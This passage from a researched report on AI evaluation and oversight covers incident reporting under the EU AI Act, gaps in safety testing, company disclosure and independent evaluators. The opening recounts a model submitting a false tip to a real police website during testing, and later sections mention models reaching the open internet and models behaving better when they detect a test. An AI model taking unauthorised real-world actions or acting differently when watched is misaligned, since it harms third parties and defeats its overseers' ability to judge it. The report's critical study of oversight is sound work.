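The incident happened during a company's own test rather than in customer use, but the model was already on sale and the police site was real. Anthropic had a record of what the model did from the first day, but nobody had checked it for this kind of action, and a log does little to prevent harm until someone checks it.

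The police could not have raised the alarm either, because their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This saved investigators' time, but it also meant that nobody asked who had sent the tip. Even an officer who read it might have assumed a human prankster had sent it.

Developers can search old records on a very large scale. The Next Web reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts while investigating models that had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. But a search can miss incidents that don't fit its criteria. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had deliberately sent the model to real websites, so a search for unexpected internet access could easily have missed the case.

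Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four groups, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged that the cases had minimal impact. That seems fair for a tip submitted through one such form, which a spam filter blocked before any detective read it, though the tip could have done more damage if it had got through. Anthropic also notified the government agencies involved, but did not name the organisations in its public report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This protects the organisations, but outsiders can learn less than they could from a detailed accident report.

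### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some monitoring and reporting. Its strictest rules for AI systems cover those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The company that provides such a system must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. An organisation that uses the system must also monitor it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents.

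The provider must then report a serious incident to the national authority. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have separate duties. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice suggests specific deadlines.

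| Event | Deadline for high-risk systems | Deadline in the code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect.

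The definition leaves out most near misses. A false tip that harmed nobody would probably not count as a serious incident, and neither would a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist caught in time. Authorities will therefore see few near misses, which people in aviation find most useful for preventing accidents, unless companies report them voluntarily.

The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. If the Philadelphia tip had been reportable under the 15-day rule, Anthropic would have met the deadline by giving notice nine days after discovering the tip, even though 81 days had passed since the model sent it. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent such delays, so regulators will need to check how companies search their records as well as how quickly they report what they find.

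## What do AI companies evaluate in practice, and who checks them?

AI companies mostly evaluate what their models produce, and they run most of those evaluations themselves. Outside researchers describe their own tests for problems such as bias in more detail than the companies do, but they cannot measure things only the developer knows, such as how much electricity it used to train a model. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced much deeper access for a few outside evaluators. The companies still choose these evaluators and can remove some information from the published results.

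### Few evaluations involve people

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and mid-December 2023. Most examined only a model's outputs. For the same period, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that under 6% of evaluations covered human interaction and under 10% covered a system's wider context.

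The collection had other gaps. Only four evaluations tested audio and none tested video, although systems that generated convincing voices and music already existed. Of the 95 evaluations of bias and toxic content, 23% measured bias by how models link occupations to two genders, such as by assuming that a nurse is a woman. These tests cannot detect bias about age, religion or disability.

Convenience explains part of this pattern. Developers published many of the evaluations in announcements of new models that focused on capability. Outsiders could send prompts to a model through its developer interface but usually could not examine its training data or filters.

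The count ends in 2023. Since then, researchers have run larger studies with users, including the Oxford study of medical chatbots and the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. These studies show that evaluators can examine how people use a system, given enough time and money. The share of such evaluations may not have risen, though, because the number of benchmarks has probably grown too.

### What developers report about social impact

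*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports that developers published with 186 models, as well as 248 sources that appeared after release. Of those later sources, 211 came solely from third parties. The researchers looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

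They scored each topic from 0 to 3 for detail. On bias, for example, a report would score 0 if it did not mention the topic, 1 if it only stated "We check for bias", 2 if it gave a result on a named benchmark with little explanation, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result and put it in context.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party sources by searching for evaluations of these seven topics, so a university group that had never studied privacy would not appear under that topic, while a developer that ignored privacy would score 0. A paper that covered bias in full detail and nothing else would average 0.43 across all seven topics, so the third-party average almost certainly excludes topics a source did not address.

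The scores therefore support a narrower conclusion, that outsiders who evaluate a topic usually explain what they did, while developers usually say little. Developers' reports at release were even less detailed, averaging about 0.56, so the 0.77 figure probably includes material they published later.

The table shows how the release reports changed. The yearly figures are averages of the paper's quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models.

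| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average of all seven topics | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Some of the decline may come from new developers that report little, but individual companies also disclosed less over time. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar trends at Google and Anthropic. The bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter had only 11 models, so the rise may not mark a recovery.

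Company averages also depend on the topic. In a sample of providers, Meta averaged 1.18 and Anthropic 0.51, and much of the difference came from environmental costs, where Meta scored 2.75 and Anthropic 0. These scores measure how much a company discloses. A company could score 3 for a detailed account of a badly designed test, or of a good test that its model failed.

The study also leaves out evaluations of models built into particular products, so a company that tested its AI tutor carefully with students would get no credit for that work. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because these concerned other subjects, such as biological threats.

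### Who tests the most capable models

Developers of the most capable models often publish a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 of these documents to the organisations that carried them out. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The average card contained about seven evaluations, and outsiders did about two of them.

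The same few outside groups appear in different developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true picture could be better or worse. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a months-long investigation.

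Internal testing lets a developer find and fix problems long before a model is released, but outsiders have to trust the developer's choice of tests and its account of the results.

### Missing methods

Some topics get little attention because evaluators lack good ways to measure them. Reuel and colleagues include privacy and the working conditions of data labellers among these. One of the ten developers they interviewed called designing new evaluation frameworks "incredibly time consuming". A law that required companies to report on such topics might just produce unreliable numbers.

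Evaluators in a hurry tend to reuse existing tests. Rauh and colleagues describe how this happened with Winogender and WinoBias, two sets of sentences originally used to test whether software could work out whom a pronoun referred to. For example, if a sentence mentions a doctor and a secretary and then "she", a biased program may pick the secretary even when "she" refers to the doctor. Developers later used these sentences to test large models for bias in general, and the same idea spread to image generators. A model could do well on all these tests and still show other biases, such as describing disabled people as children.

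Where tools do exist, companies' staff often lack the knowledge to use them properly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on making AI fair, safe, private or understandable. More than 120 of the studies found that even those responsible for this work often lacked expertise or training.

One study found that many practitioners applied every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. In another study, people tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the column for sex. This often fails because a model can infer much of that information from a first name or a job title.

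More than 100 of the studies found guidelines and tools too abstract for the work people were doing. Bias in a loan decision and bias in a chatbot's tone need different tests, yet only 19 studies proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

### Results that teams cannot use

Even a successful measurement may not lead to any changes. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who built products with language models, mostly models from other companies. Seventeen struggled to turn their evaluation results into improvements.

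Seventeen participants on these teams collected feedback from users and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, while 13 used automated tests. Published evaluations therefore probably understate how often product teams study their users. None of the participants ran a large general benchmark suite on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless".

Much of the feedback was too vague to help. A team cannot tell from a thumbs-down whether a legal answer cited the wrong case or was merely too long. One team tested a training chatbot with a younger Black woman, who found it patronising. The team believed her but did not know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies.

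Scores caused similar trouble. One participant's team measured groundedness, the extent to which the chatbot's answers relied on the documents it had retrieved. The participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product if the scores were bad. Nobody answered the second question, and the best plan anyone offered was to watch for trends.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about a company's documents, and 50 of the answers contain unsupported claims. The model might be making things up, or the search tool might be giving it the wrong pages. If the testers record what the tool retrieved, they may find that the right page was missing in 40 of the 50 cases. The team then knows to fix the search tool before paying for a better model.

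Teams can also decide in advance what they will do about each result. One participant used Leveson's hazard analysis to connect every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met. The same participant said it was also common for evaluators to report problems late in development and for the team to release the product anyway.

Twelve participants relied on "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system informally and judges whether it feels right. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that companies should support these checks instead of treating them as a stopgap until better metrics exist. That makes sense for a first look, or for qualities such as humour. But the main weakness of vibe checks is that the people who build a system may not notice its faults, as happened with the patronising chatbot.

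The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences. It describes a plausible difficulty in detail but cannot show how common that difficulty is across the industry.

### Missing incentives

Environmental costs are the clearest case where a lack of methods is not the main obstacle. Developers reported these costs in some detail in 2022 and then largely stopped. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies did not want to look bad. Another said their company downplayed bias because of the political climate.

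The second interviewee also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or meet a legal requirement. This fits the scores, which show that developers covered sensitive content more consistently than the other topics, because a chatbot that produces hate speech can embarrass its maker within hours, while one that gives slightly worse answers to one group of people may never reach the news.

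More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that companies gave responsible AI work too little priority compared with other development. Teams were short of staff and often had to fit their evaluations into schedules set by others. Startups had even less room for this work than large companies.

Law can change these priorities. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank concerns, probably because of data protection laws. Yet the privacy score in developers' release reports averaged only 0.24 in 2025. Those laws mainly require companies to protect people's data, and a company can comply without publishing a test of whether its model leaks private information. To improve public reporting, a rule would have to require companies to publish such tests.

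The review also describes progress. Before 2023, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, or had done so only after a public scandal. More recent studies describe permanent procedures and specialised jobs. In some companies, careful documentation counts towards employees' performance targets.

Companies may be doing more evaluation while publishing less of it, which would explain why this seems to conflict with the decline in public reporting. The available evidence cannot settle the question, because Reuel and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, while most of the studies in the review relied on interviews with employees. Employees may describe their company's procedures more favourably than an observer would. Only three studies observed people at work (a method called contextual inquiry), and two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors also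 work at Microsoft Research, although the review is frank about the industry's failings.

### Missing access

Even outside evaluators with good methods and strong motives need information that only the developer has, such as how many people labelled its data, where they lived and what they earned. Just 15 of the 186 release reports addressed this topic, and there is almost no third-party work on it.

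Developers can lack the facts they need to estimate a model's emissions. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some cloud providers will not reveal where their data centres are. Electricity is much cleaner in some places than in others. Training a model with 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity would emit 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the supply emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 700 tonnes if it emits 700 grams.

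Rao and colleagues found that information also gets lost between a model's developer and the companies that build on it. Privacy rules add to the problem in healthcare, where Deng and colleagues found that developers struggled to share data with outside clinicians. As a result, the people best placed to spot a medical error may never see the relevant cases.

### What the companies say

A developer cannot evaluate every use of a general-purpose model, and this is the strongest argument in the companies' defense. Reuel and colleagues accept it, and left deployments out partly for this reason. It makes sense for the developer to test the model and for a hospital to test how its staff use it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run their own chatbots, and they are responsible for those products just as a hospital is responsible for its chatbot.

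Companies do study these products to some extent. Anthropic uses Clio to learn what people ask Claude for, Google co-produced the tutoring trial in Sierra Leone, and OpenAI funded Penda's 2025 study of AI Consult. Someone who read only the system cards could easily miss this work.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. The company explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of evaluations somebody built, and that the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. It uses the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add.

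Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. In one of its examples, a person wants to know the right dose of a drug and could come to harm by accident. Testing the model's reply is worthwhile, but the test ends there, so finding out whether the person misread the dose would take a study of users.

Some companies now set out their reasoning as well as their scores. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

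Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. One part concerns misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic breaks the argument into numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. It then lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

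This format lets critics dispute a particular claim instead of a general assurance. But the company still writes the claims and selects the evidence. The report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is the company's own model, so the review is hardly independent.

A safety case could also cover the people around a system. Suppose a company argued that its chatbot was safe for people deciding whether to go to hospital. It might claim that the chatbot recognises emergencies, which a benchmark could support. It would also have to claim that people describe their symptoms well enough and follow the advice. The Oxford results suggest that this second claim would often be the weak point.

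### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture. Evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

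The company says some of its safety information would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see this information in private and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker. A delay is more harmful if the report contains a warning that people already using the model need.

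An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), drew on an unredacted version of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and other materials. This access let METR describe the redactions as well as the argument, while readers of the public version could not have judged what Anthropic had removed. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

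Evaluators also have a technical reason to want more access. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better then. Suppose a model never acts harmfully when it detects a test, but does so 10% of the time otherwise. If it detects 80% of tests, testers will see harmful actions in only 2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate.

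Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to look inside the model as well as at its answers. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from this change, but the argument holds regardless, because an evaluator who sees only answers may be unable to tell a safe model from one that has detected that it is being tested.

### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of such arrangements useful. An evaluator working inside the company can still ask the wrong question or run too few tests to rule out a rare failure.

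Readers could judge an evaluator's report much better if it listed what the evaluator had examined, what the company had refused to provide, and which findings would have led to a different conclusion. The company could keep its secrets and would only have to let the evaluator say that some evidence was missing.

The choice of what to evaluate matters as much as the quality of the evaluation. METR's published reviews at Anthropic cover the company's risk reports, and SecureBio's expertise is in biology. The risks they study are serious, and finding evidence of them often requires deep access. But a company could have excellent evaluators for all these risks and still not know whether nurses notice its chatbot's mistakes or whether voters who ask it where to vote get to the right polling place.

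The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company might cite a favourable review of its defences against biological weapons when a customer asks about bias. Aswad similarly questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

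People outside an AI company can evaluate some everyday harms. Researchers ran the Oxford study through ordinary developer interfaces, and a hospital can observe its own staff. They mostly need money, users who agree to take part and a stable version of the system. Usage records would also help them choose realistic tasks. A company that offered these things to universities, schools and hospitals could do a lot for sociotechnical evaluation without revealing how it trains its models.

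### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank. METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement and cannot order it to withdraw a model, so their influence depends largely on what they publish and how others react.

An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how honestly they report. Factories there had to hire and pay their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These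 auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

An independent verification body could run a similar scheme for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the body would choose the evaluators, pay them and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Evaluators could then report bad results without fear of losing a client. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leads to more outside evaluation but does not by itself remove the evaluator's dependence on the company.

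The scheme would be harder to run for AI than for factories. Random assignment has little effect if only a handful of groups can do the work, and the mapping of system cards suggests that the pool is small. A second inspector can check a factory's result by measuring the chimney's smoke again, but two AI evaluators may disagree about whether an answer is demeaning, so they would first need a shared definition. The developer would also have to keep the same version of the model available for the second test.

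Someone would also have to check what companies do with the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses public evidence of how companies have responded to outside evaluations, so it can cover only disclosed responses. Companies could make this checking much easier by publishing what they changed in response to each finding, or why they changed nothing, and by letting the evaluator repeat the test.
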